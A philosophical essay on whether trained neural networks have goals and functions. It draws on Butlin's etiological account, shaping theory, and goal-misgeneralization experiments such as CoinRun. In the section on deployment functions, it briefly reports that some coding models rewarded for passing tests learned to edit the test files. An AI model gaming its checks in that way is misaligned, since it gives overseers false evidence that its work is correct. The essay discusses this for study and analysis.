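Both kinds of training preserve weights that have the right effects, so either can give weights functions. After reinforcement learning, one can also explain some outputs by how they contribute to reward later in the episode. Butlin attributes the goal to the whole system because only the whole system interacts with its surroundings over an episode.

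The learning method doesn't have to represent what each action leads to. In Monte Carlo control, the software runs many episodes, records the total reward that followed each action in each state, and favors the actions with higher averages. Butlin considers this enough for agency because an action's consequences affect the totals. Policy-gradient training multiplies the update for each action by the reward for the episode, so it should be enough for the same reason.

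### Mazes, chess and language models

The one-weight maze network fails Butlin's test because its single turn ends the trial and so affects no later input. Researchers call a task like this a bandit problem, and Butlin says that systems for solving bandit problems are generally not agents. The network's turning habit therefore has a function but no goal.

If the network also has to steer the mouse up the stem, it does have a goal on Butlin's account, even if it stores only two fixed responses, "forward" in the stem and "left" at the junction. A step forward earns no reward by itself, but training strengthens it because it brings the mouse closer to the junction. These extra steps need a kind of explanation that a single turn doesn't, but the network differs very little from one that only makes the turn, and neither represents the reward.

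The chess networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's judgments are a harder case, because they all learned from labels. Under Butlin's conditions, the version that outputs a move directly has no goal. But Butlin allows that reasoning at the time of acting can supply the sensitivity to instrumental value, as in a hypothetical chatbot that predicts how a user would respond to each possible remark and evaluates the conversation that would follow. By the same standard, the version that compares the chances of winning after each move arguably has a goal, even though its network learned only by supervised training.

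In pretraining, a language model predicts the next word of a text, and the feedback is the word that came next. Its prediction doesn't change what it reads afterward, so Butlin concludes that a model with only this training is not an agent. When people use the model, its own words become part of its input, so choosing a word for what it makes possible later would be useful, but the model had no chance to learn this in pretraining. Some translation programs use beam search, which compares several complete sentences before outputting one. Butlin denies that this is agency, because the program selects the sentence for its likelihood and not for its effect on later inputs.

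When a model is trained by reinforcement learning, each word of its reasoning becomes input for the next, and the reward comes after the answer. A step in the reasoning receives no reward itself, but training strengthens it if good answers tend to follow. This seems to meet both of Butlin's conditions. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, an early model with some training of this kind, but doesn't say whether it is an agent.

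The answer may depend on what counts as one output. Writing a reply is a long episode if each word is an action, but if the whole reply is one action, the training is a bandit problem again, with a prompt, a reply and a score. The weight updates are identical either way, because the log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words. So for single replies, Butlin's test can have two results for the same training. The ambiguity disappears when a model learns from tasks with many steps, such as running a program, reading the error message and trying again, because the model's outputs then change what comes back from outside before the episode ends.

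Models trained on such tasks therefore have goals on Butlin's account, but their pretraining still explains much of what they do. Supervised and reinforcement learning can both contribute to a single behavior, as they did to the nonsense reply in Nautiyal's experiment. Asking which of a model's outputs reinforcement learning explains is therefore more informative than asking whether the model as a whole has goals.

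### Frozen networks and mimics

On one view, an agent is a system that can still learn to act for instrumental reasons. An untrained network attached to its training program would then already be an agent, even while it acts at random. It would stop being one when developers stopped updating its weights, which they often do before release.

Butlin finds this view somewhat attractive but prefers to start with actions, defined as outputs with the right kind of cause. A frozen network still produces its outputs because of the rewards that shaped it, so it keeps its goals. An untrained network has no goals and acquires them gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

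The one-weight maze network can illustrate this growth, although it has a function but no goal. After one update, it turns left 56% of the time instead of 50%. If the random draws are the same with and without the update, about one left turn in nine would not have occurred without it. After 100 updates, about half of the left turns would not have occurred without training. The rest would have occurred anyway, since an untrained network turns left half the time.

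*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) takes a position close to the rival view. It distinguishes systems that pursue only the goals they were given from agents, which can develop new ones. For example, an animal that has learned to crack open one kind of object may start trying to open others. The frozen maze habit can't do this. But a language model with frozen weights can take up a new task mid-conversation, so anyone who holds the rival view has to say whether changes in a model's activations and context count as learning.

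If they do, released language models can still be agents. If only weight changes count, engineers can end a system's agency by switching off its updates, even though its next action will be the same. This is strange if the aim is to explain that action, which favors Butlin's view. The ability to learn matters more if the aim is to predict how the system will respond when conditions change.

Butlin uses "goal" in a narrow sense that isn't meant to capture what a person has in mind when acting, or the difference between an animal's goal-directed actions and its habits. A frozen network can therefore have a goal in this sense even if it fails every devaluation test.

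Engineers can also record what a reward-trained network does in each situation and train a second network, by supervised learning, to do the same. Butlin holds that this mimic has no goals, however well it matches the original, because its training depended only on how closely its outputs matched the recorded actions. The instrumental value of those actions explains why they were in the data, but it played no part in how the mimic learned from them.

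So two networks could act alike in every situation while only one had goals. Butlin accepts this but argues that an account based on present causes would have trouble telling AlexNet and DQN apart, because neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. But DQN compares estimates of future reward when it acts, while AlexNet compares the probabilities of labels. Someone who bases goals on representations can use that difference to distinguish them. Butlin's argument works better for policy networks that output an action directly, because their outputs are not estimates of reward.

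### Whether gradient descent is selection

Most etiological accounts took natural selection as their model. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note that large pretrained models clearly undergo something like learning, but that it is less clear whether they undergo the relevant kind of selection. Gradient descent usually changes a single network in small steps, and networks don't compete or reproduce in the process.

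Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a training method that looks more like evolution. The software adds a small random number to every weight and measures the resulting change in the loss, ΔU. It keeps the mutated network with probability

min(1, e^(−βΔU))

and otherwise returns to the previous weights. It always keeps an improvement, and the number β sets how strictly it rejects changes for the worse. The random numbers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. For small σ, the average change in the weights at each step is approximately

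−(βσ²/2) ∇U

which is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2.

In the one-weight maze, the loss can be defined as the negative of the expected reward. At t = 0, the slope of the expected reward is 0.25. If β is 2 and σ is 0.1, the step size is 0.01 and the average change in the weight is 0.0025. The standard deviation of the mutations is 40 times as large as that average change, so the weight wanders widely in a single run, and only the average over many runs follows the gradient.

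Whitelam and colleagues also tested a strict version that never accepts a higher loss. It corresponds to gradient descent with steps of fixed length. They used it to train a network with 7,489 parameters to reproduce a sine curve. Averaged over many runs, the weights were essentially the same as under gradient descent, except when the mutations were too large.

Mutation training doesn't need a population either, since it compares one network with one altered version and keeps one of the two. Even if this is selection, someone who believes that history determines functions can't conclude that gradient descent is selection too just because the two methods give the same results on average. On that view, Butlin's mimic lacks the original's goals even though it produces the same results.

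A better reason to group the two methods together is that in both, the effect of the weights on the loss helps determine which weights the network ends up with. Mutation training tries a variant and keeps it if the loss falls. Gradient descent calculates which nearby variants would lower the loss, without having to try them. Reinforcement learning also involves real trials, but of actions rather than whole networks. The network turns both left and right, and the rewards determine which turn becomes more common.

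In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) argues that adaptation requires neither a population nor reproduction. A system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each state tends to last about as long as the states just before it. The last condition allows the process to build on earlier improvements. Arthur's example is a single lock, so there is no population or reproduction. The lock has 23 letter wheels and opens at one phrase. At one guess per second, opening it would take about 10²⁵ years if someone spun all the wheels each time, but about ten minutes if they left each correct letter in place.

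Arthur applies the three conditions to stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient training, which picks a random sample of the training data at each step. This random sampling makes the weights vary. Bad weights produce larger gradients, so they change faster than good ones. Small steps keep each state similar to the last.

Arthur argues that training can still count as evolution even though the gradient directs the variation, because variation in selective breeding isn't purely random either, and breeding meets the standard conditions for evolution. The comparison is imperfect, because a breeder chooses among animals that have already been born, while a gradient determines the direction of the change. Arthur includes neural networks mainly to stimulate ideas, but the argument at least shows that a single system can adapt without competitors.

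Defining adaptation by how long a state lasts causes more trouble, because a weight can last even when the network performs badly. In the maze, the average update is p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 at a weight of either 4.53 or −4.53. A network that nearly always turns right, and so earns almost nothing, therefore changes as slowly at first as one that nearly always earns the reward. A weight has a function only if its effects help explain why training kept it.

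Shea avoids the dispute over the word "selection" by listing learning from feedback as a separate source of functions alongside natural selection. Butlin explains that Shea includes learning because, like selection, it is a way nature builds complex systems that reliably bring about certain outcomes. Gradient training is a clear case of learning from feedback, so it can give weights functions whether or not it counts as selection.

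Something a trained network does isn't necessarily one of its functions. *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience* (Elber-Dorozko) gives the example of someone who finds a light bulb and models it as a device for producing heat. The bulb does produce heat, but as a side effect of being designed to produce light. The paper is about brains, but the same caution applies to neural networks. When a reward for a whole answer strengthens its filler along with its decisive step, the filler gets no function if it did nothing to earn the reward.

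### Functions from people's intentions

Networks are artifacts, and the functions of artifacts may come from people's intentions instead. On the intentional accounts that *Why functions are not special dispositions* describes, a screwdriver is for driving screws because somebody made it with a plan for that use. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* reports criticism of both etiological and intentional accounts. Etiological accounts fit artificial systems imperfectly because engineers arrange the selection. Critics of intentional accounts doubt that designers' intentions can explain how artifacts acquire new functions.

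Networks raise a further problem because nobody plans their individual weights. Hurshman argued in 2024 that engineers' intentions do not give the components of opaque networks functions, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about what the components do. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a June 2026 conference paper on what the internal states of AI models represent, tries to answer this argument.

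The paper proposes that a system has a "deployment function" to do whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its function, even if its training only rewarded predicting the next word. A component gets its own function from how it contributes to the system's function, even if nobody knows what the component does.

The paper's example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans could not have known this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The paper concludes that forming those plates was the minerals' function. In the same way, part of a network could have the function of detecting edges in pictures even if no engineer knows that part exists.

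Unlike Cummins's causal roles, deployment functions provide a standard for malfunction, because people intend the system to behave in a certain way. They also allow a component to misrepresent something. Etiological functions do both too, but the paper argues that deployment functions better suit research on the insides of networks, which usually aims to explain how a model performs its current tasks and where it will fail.

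That last claim goes too far. Some coding models rewarded for passing tests have learned to edit the test files. If a company deploys such a model to write correct code, it malfunctions whenever it edits a test. Calling this a malfunction doesn't explain why the model edits tests, but its training history does. Researchers often need this history to predict failures, as with Leela's learned preference for safe moves.

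A deployment function can also change while the network stays the same. Engineers might use the left-turning maze network to fetch cheese one week and as an example of a bad habit in a lecture the next, without changing how it turns. If they used its randomly generated twin for the same jobs, the twin would have the same deployment functions. Deployment functions are useful for describing what people want from a network, but they don't help explain why a frozen network turns left.

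### Copies, students and merged networks

Developers can copy a trained language model onto thousands of computers, most of which took no part in its training. Butlin's claims are about particular implementations of an algorithm, not algorithms in the abstract. If each implementation had to do the learning itself to have goals, hardly any running copy of a trained model would have them. More plausibly, copies inherit the history of their weights. The original rewards still help explain what a copy does, because the copying program reproduced weights that those rewards had shaped. Millikan's account easily covers this case because it bases functions on copying.

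If a copy of a network inherits the original's goals, it is harder to deny that a network trained to mimic has goals too. A program that copies files is no more sensitive to instrumental value than supervised learning is, since it reproduces whatever numbers the file contains. Engineers often use distillation, which trains one network, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's behavior also depends on the rewards used to train the teacher, through the teacher's outputs.

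Butlin could reply that a file copy preserves the teacher's internal mechanism, while distillation preserves only its behavior. This difference is real in a large network, where a student may reach the same answers by another method, but it disappears in the one-weight maze. Suppose the teacher turns left with probability q = 0.989, and the student starts with a weight of 0, so it turns left with probability p = 0.5. With the standard loss for matching probabilities, each update changes the student's weight in proportion to q − p, so the updates stop only when p equals q, at a weight of 4.53. The student and the file copy then have the same weight, and in both cases the explanation leads back to the teacher's rewards.

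Butlin wouldn't attribute a goal even to this teacher, because it makes only one decision. But the same problem arises if the maze is longer and the teacher has one weight for each decision. Butlin must either deny that file copies have goals or accept that goals can pass through a process that is itself insensitive to instrumental value. The second is more plausible. Whether a student has its teacher's goals would then depend on how much of the teacher's mechanism it reproduces, not just on whether it learned by supervised training.

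Millikan's definition arguably gives the maze student the same function as its teacher, because the student's habit copies an earlier habit and exists partly because that earlier habit earned rewards. Millikan's and Butlin's historical accounts can therefore treat the same student differently, although Millikan's conclusion is about functions and Butlin's is about goals.

Engineers sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights. Merging maze networks with weights of 4.53 and 6.90 produces a network with a weight of about 5.72, which turns left 99.7% of the time. No training run produced that weight, but rewards for left turns shaped both of the original weights, so the merged network's habit of turning left can plausibly inherit their function. If the original weights are 4.53 and −4.53, the average is 0, so the merged network turns at random and has no habit for the two networks'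 training to explain.

Merging large networks could also produce an ability that neither original had. The ability can't inherit a function from earlier cases, because there were none. But if engineers make many merged networks, test them and keep the best, the ability may become the reason a particular network is kept. This is ordinary selection among variants, and it could give the ability a function without further training.

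### A duplicate with no history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical duplicate of a living man, called Swampman. The duplicate talks and acts as the man would but has no ancestors and no past. Most etiological theories imply that his organs have no functions and his thoughts have no content. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor 1998) describes a version in which the man is having a heart attack when the duplicate appears, and both clutch their chests. The man's heart is failing to do what hearts were selected to do, but on an etiological account nothing is wrong with the duplicate's heart, because it has no function to fail at.

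Butlin accepts the corresponding conclusion that Swampman would not be an agent at first. Defenders of etiological theories generally reply that they are describing what functions and representations are, not analyzing everyday concepts, so intuitions about bizarre cases count for little. Lalor suggests that the intuition partly reflects how improbable Swampman is. In ordinary life, anything that looks and behaves like a duck also has a duck's history.

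The case is realistic for small networks. A random number generator can easily produce a maze weight near 4.53, though nobody will get a working language model by drawing billions of weights at random. The etiological verdict is also easier to accept for this twin than for Swampman. Past rewards did not make the twin turn left, and nothing in the twin represents a reward that could explain the turn instead, whereas Swampman's thoughts seem to explain what he does now.

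A duplicate of the maze planner is closer to Swampman. It contains numbers that work like predictions of reward, and changing them would change its next turn. An etiological theorist about representation would deny that they are predictions, because nothing in the duplicate's past gave them the function of tracking reward. But the numbers have the same effects whether or not they are predictions, so accepting the theorist's view wouldn't change anyone's forecast of the duplicate's next move.

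Lalor looks for a middle position in which Swampman's states can gain content very quickly through contact with his surroundings. Suppose Swampman appears while the original man is about to wave away a fly. Swampman's hand starts to move too, but he keeps waving and following the fly with his eyes only if there is a fly near him. Once he is doing so, Lalor argues, the states that guide his hand are about the fly. If something moved him from planet to planet every instant, he would have no such contact, so his states would have no content.

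Applied to networks, this proposal would help a duplicate planner that can see the cheese and correct its course. It would do little for the frozen twin of the maze habit, which turns left whatever happens. The twin can begin to acquire a history if engineers attach a training program. Millikan and Karen Neander hold that Swampman couldn't really learn, because no evolutionary past gave his learning mechanisms their functions. Networks don't have this problem because, as Butlin points out, learning can also get its function from the people who design it. With a step size of 1, one rewarded left turn would raise the twin's weight from 4.53, the value it got from the random draw, to about 4.54.

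## Which objective a training history picks out

If the maze network's training history does give its left turn a goal, that goal could be to turn left, to reach the cheese or to earn the reward, because all three happened together in every rewarded trial. Training the network to do any of the three would have produced the same weight of 4.53.

An etiological account needs a way to choose among objectives that fit the same training. The ambiguity is harmless when the objectives favor the same actions in every situation, but some agree only in the situations that training happened to include.

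### Rewards that share their best policies

Engineers sometimes add extra rewards to guide a learner toward a distant goal, a technique called shaping. A badly chosen bonus can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, how to avoid this. The engineer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

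F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor.

In a two-step example, a mouse at the start of a maze can leave at once for a reward of 0.5 or step forward to a junction for no reward. At the junction, a left turn earns 1 and a right turn earns 0, and either turn ends the trial. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 2 at the start, 5 at the junction and 0 after the trial ends. With shaping from this potential, stepping forward earns 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, and leaving at once earns 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. At the junction, a left turn earns 1 − 5 = −4 and a right turn earns 0 − 5 = −5.

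| Route | Original total | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, then left | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 2.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −1.1 |
| Leave at once | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Forward, then right | 0 | 2.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = −2.0 |

Every total falls by 2, the potential of the start, so their order stays the same. The junction's potential cancels because the mouse gains 0.9 × 5 on arriving and loses 0.9 × 5 on the next step. No later loss cancels a plain bonus of 0.5 for leaving, so it would raise that route to 1.0 and make it the best.

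Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies under any transition dynamics, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only other change to the reward guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies is multiplying all rewards by a positive number. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by identifying every change that preserves the optimal policies in a given task.

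Shaping does change the training history, since a left turn at the junction now earns −4 instead of 1. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s), provided both have the same experiences. In the example, the shaped learner starts with an estimate of 0 for "left" and receives −4, while the unshaped learner starts at 5 and receives 1, so both have an error of −4. For most ways of choosing actions, including taking the one with the highest estimate, the two learners would behave identically throughout, even though a historical account could say they were trained on different objectives.

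### Objectives that agree only in training

By contrast, "turn left" and "reach the cheese" produce identical updates but favor different actions once someone moves the cheese. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if they have the same optimal policies in every training setting. An agent trained in an ambiguous environment may keep its skills elsewhere but pursue the wrong objective, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. The quadratic example, in which two objectives led to the same weight of 0.5, was ambiguous in this sense.

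Ringer's essay discusses the best-known experiment on goal misgeneralization, which uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. In the paper that introduced the game, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the goal is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". That description contains two possible objectives, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level.

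Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated game levels for 200 million time steps. Each level had a coin against the wall at its right-hand end. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

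The agent missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence. But *CoinRun* (2023) found that its standard agent did only 3.63% better than a program that cycles through three ways of moving right, and the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly explain that margin.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

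"The right-hand end" was also ambiguous. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. So the policy seems to have learned "move right", while the critic learned something closer to "reach the wall".

### When a few levels separate the goals

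*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies training that is almost ambiguous. In one of its tasks, a mouse earns 1 point for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top left corner in all but a small share α of the training levels.

If scores range from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of the levels have the cheese outside the corner, a policy that always heads for the corner loses at most α on average, because it does as well as possible in the other levels. With α at 1%, the policy is within 0.01 of the best possible score, and training that stops slightly short of perfection may never correct it. In the experiments, standard training produced agents that went for the corner unless at least about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a similar task, with the cheese usually on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent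 the mistake, so the share needed evidently depends on the task.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that favor training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese does badly when the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods keep selecting those levels. With every version they tried, the agent learned to go to the cheese when only 1% of the original levels separated the two goals.

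The mouse that still prefers the corner after standard training is a better example of malfunction than the CoinRun agent. Some of the mouse's training levels rewarded reaching the cheese but not the corner, so there is a reason in its training history to treat the cheese as the objective. When the coin is always at the end of the level in CoinRun, no training episode separates reaching the coin from reaching the end.

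### Did the reward select for the coin?

A historical account can treat the coin as the CoinRun agent's goal and running past the coin as a malfunction. An account based on present dispositions implies that the goal is the right-hand end of the level, so running past the coin is not a failure. The historical account needs an argument for choosing the coin, because the agent also reached the right-hand end whenever it earned the coin in training.

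In 1984, the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober introduced a distinction that may help identify which objective a training history picks out. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes his illustration, a toy with three levels separated by layers with holes that get smaller toward the bottom. The toy contains small red balls, medium blue ones and large yellow ones, and when it is shaken, only the small red balls reach the bottom. There has been selection *of* red balls and *of* small balls, but selection only *for* smallness, because the balls fell through due to their size. A small green ball would also have reached the bottom, but a large red one would not.

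Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini denied that natural selection could favor one of two perfectly correlated traits over the other. They argued that such a claim depends on what would have happened if one trait had occurred without the other. Natural selection has no mind to consider that case, and they thought there were no laws of selection to settle it. Sober (2010) replied in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* that selection for a trait means that having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more. Hearts pump and thump together, but an experimenter could muffle the thump or stop the pumping and see which change harms the animal. Sober added that biology does have general models of what selection favors. For example, under certain conditions, selection favors producing daughters when a population has too many males.

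If we ask what caused the reward in CoinRun, Sober's test clearly picks out touching the coin. If the engineers had removed the coin from a training level, reaching the end would have earned no reward. By the same test, the program in the T-shaped maze rewarded turning left, and the cheese just happened to be there.

But suppose another team writes a version of CoinRun that gives 10 points for reaching the last column of the level and leaves the coin there, worth nothing. Training on either version would produce the same weights, yet Sober's test would imply that one agent learned to get coins and the other learned to reach the end. An etiological theorist can accept this, having already accepted that physical duplicates can have different functions. It is harder to see how this difference in function could help explain anything either agent does. The trained maze network and its random twin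 at least got their weights from different events, whereas the difference between the two CoinRun programs never affected a weight.

### Flies or small dark things

The coin and the right-hand end occur together, like smallness and redness in the toy. By contrast, moving right causes the agent to touch the coin, which causes it to earn the reward. Philosophers have argued for decades over a similar causal chain in frogs.

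A leopard frog shoots out its tongue at any small dark thing that moves past at the right distance and speed, including a pellet. Where frogs evolved, these things were usually flies (philosophers ignore the rest of the frog's diet for simplicity). On an etiological theory of content, what the frog's internal signal represents depends on what its detector was selected for tracking. The detector could have been selected for tracking small dark moving things, flies or food.

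According to Artiga, most defenders of such theories reply with counterfactuals. They argue that the detector is for flies because it would not have evolved if small dark things had usually been pellets, and because frogs would have evolved a detector for red triangles if flies had looked like red triangles. Ruth Millikan and Lawrence Shapiro use the same kind of argument to conclude that the detector is for food, since frogs would not have evolved to catch flies if flies had not been food.

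Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths objected that the argument can be taken further. If food had not improved the frog's fitness, the frog would have evolved to catch whatever did. Every representation in every animal would then be about things that enhance fitness, which is absurd. They concluded that the descriptions belong to different levels of explanation. A neuroanatomist can correctly say that the frog detects small dark things, and an ecologist can correctly say that it detects flies.

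Artiga rejects this solution, partly because it makes what the frog represents depend on the explainer's interests. Artiga also points out that the descriptions are not related as "scarlet" and "red" are, since everything scarlet must be red but a fly need not be food. Artiga still agrees that the counterfactual argument misuses Sober's distinction. One difference is that in Sober's test the toy stays the same and the ball changes, whereas in the argument about red triangles the frogs have evolved a different detector.

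The same argument gives two different answers for CoinRun. If moving right had not led to coins, training would not have strengthened the tendency to move right, so that tendency seems to be for getting coins. But if coins had earned nothing and gems had earned 10 points, the agent would have learned whatever led to gems, so the tendency seems to be for earning reward. By that reasoning, every network trained by reinforcement learning has the same goal, so the goal doesn't distinguish an agent that plays CoinRun from one that plays chess.

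In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier (2018) defends accepting more than one answer. Certain brain cells in toads fire at worm-shaped things, including a distasteful red earthworm. Karen Neander held that the cells represent "wormy" things, which helps explain how the toad's visual system works. Carolyn Price held that they represent prey, which explains why snapping is appropriate. Collier argues that they represent both, because scientists need both explanations.

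A similar division seems right for CoinRun. "It moves right" describes what the policy does, and "moving right used to get the coin" explains why training produced that policy. Sober's definition of an adaptation allows both, since a trait is an adaptation for an effect if selection favored the trait because it caused that effect. But neither Sober's distinction nor the frog dispute shows that the coin is a goal the agent pursues when it runs past one. To predict where the agent will run, engineers need to know what its policy responds to, which they learned by moving the coin.

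### Several objectives in sequence

The networks discussed so far each had a single training objective. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on either one objective or two in sequence, with 3 million steps for each stage. Each objective was to find an object of a certain color and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Reaching the object earned 1 point, and each step that didn't reach it subtracted 0.1. They then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one the agent reached first, testing 276 pairs with 100 trials each.

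The agents had fairly consistent preferences, even though training had never required them to choose between these pairs. Scores for each object, fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices, predicted which object the agent preferred in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The first stage of training also had lasting effects. An agent that had learned to find blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, as well as crosses.

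When the two goals shared a feature, their order mattered. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises the values of that goal's features until the object reaches a fixed target. In a simplified version, all values start at 0, the target is 1, and color and shape rise equally:

| After training on | Red | Diamond | Cross |
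|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the second stage, a red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so the agent has less to learn about crosses. If blue is worth 0, the agent in the middle row would prefer a blue diamond to a blue cross, even though its latest training rewarded only crosses. The real agents learned some features, especially the cross shape, more easily than others, so their preferences did not follow these numbers exactly.

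Brown and Young's full model predicted the preferred object in 88% of the clear cases. A version that used only the latest goal was correct in 77%, and one that used both goals but ignored their order was correct in 87%. Order therefore matters in particular cases but explains little of the overall variation. The experiments used one type of network, at most two stages, and one training run per sequence.

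These results make it hard to assign the goal of one training stage to a whole network. On Godfrey-Smith's recent-history view, the latest stage would determine the goal, which works when later training overwrites the earlier habit. But the pursuit of blue diamonds would then have no function, even though rewards for reaching them produced it.

Choosing the objective used in the longest stage works no better, because both stages were equally long here. A stage's length is also a poor measure of its influence. In the one-weight maze, the first 100 updates changed the network's behavior far more than the next 900.

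A more promising rule is to ask which rewards maintain a disposition. The agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses was rewarded in both stages for approaching red things, so both stages count toward its preference for red. Its preference for diamonds is harder to place, because the second stage included no diamonds and so neither rewarded that preference nor directly trained against it. In living things, a trait that selection no longer maintains tends to decay as mutations accumulate, so a trait's survival is some evidence that it has recently been useful. A network's weights don't decay in this way unless the training program shrinks them, so a disposition can survive simply because nothing has changed it.

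For networks, a historical account should therefore also include the rewards that first produced a disposition, unless later training has rebuilt it for another reason. Different dispositions in one network could then have different functions, dating from different stages. Language models usually go through more training stages than these agents. Belief-based tests of reward-seeking can show how far such a model now follows what it thinks its graders want, but researchers also need to compare checkpoints to find out which stage made it do so.
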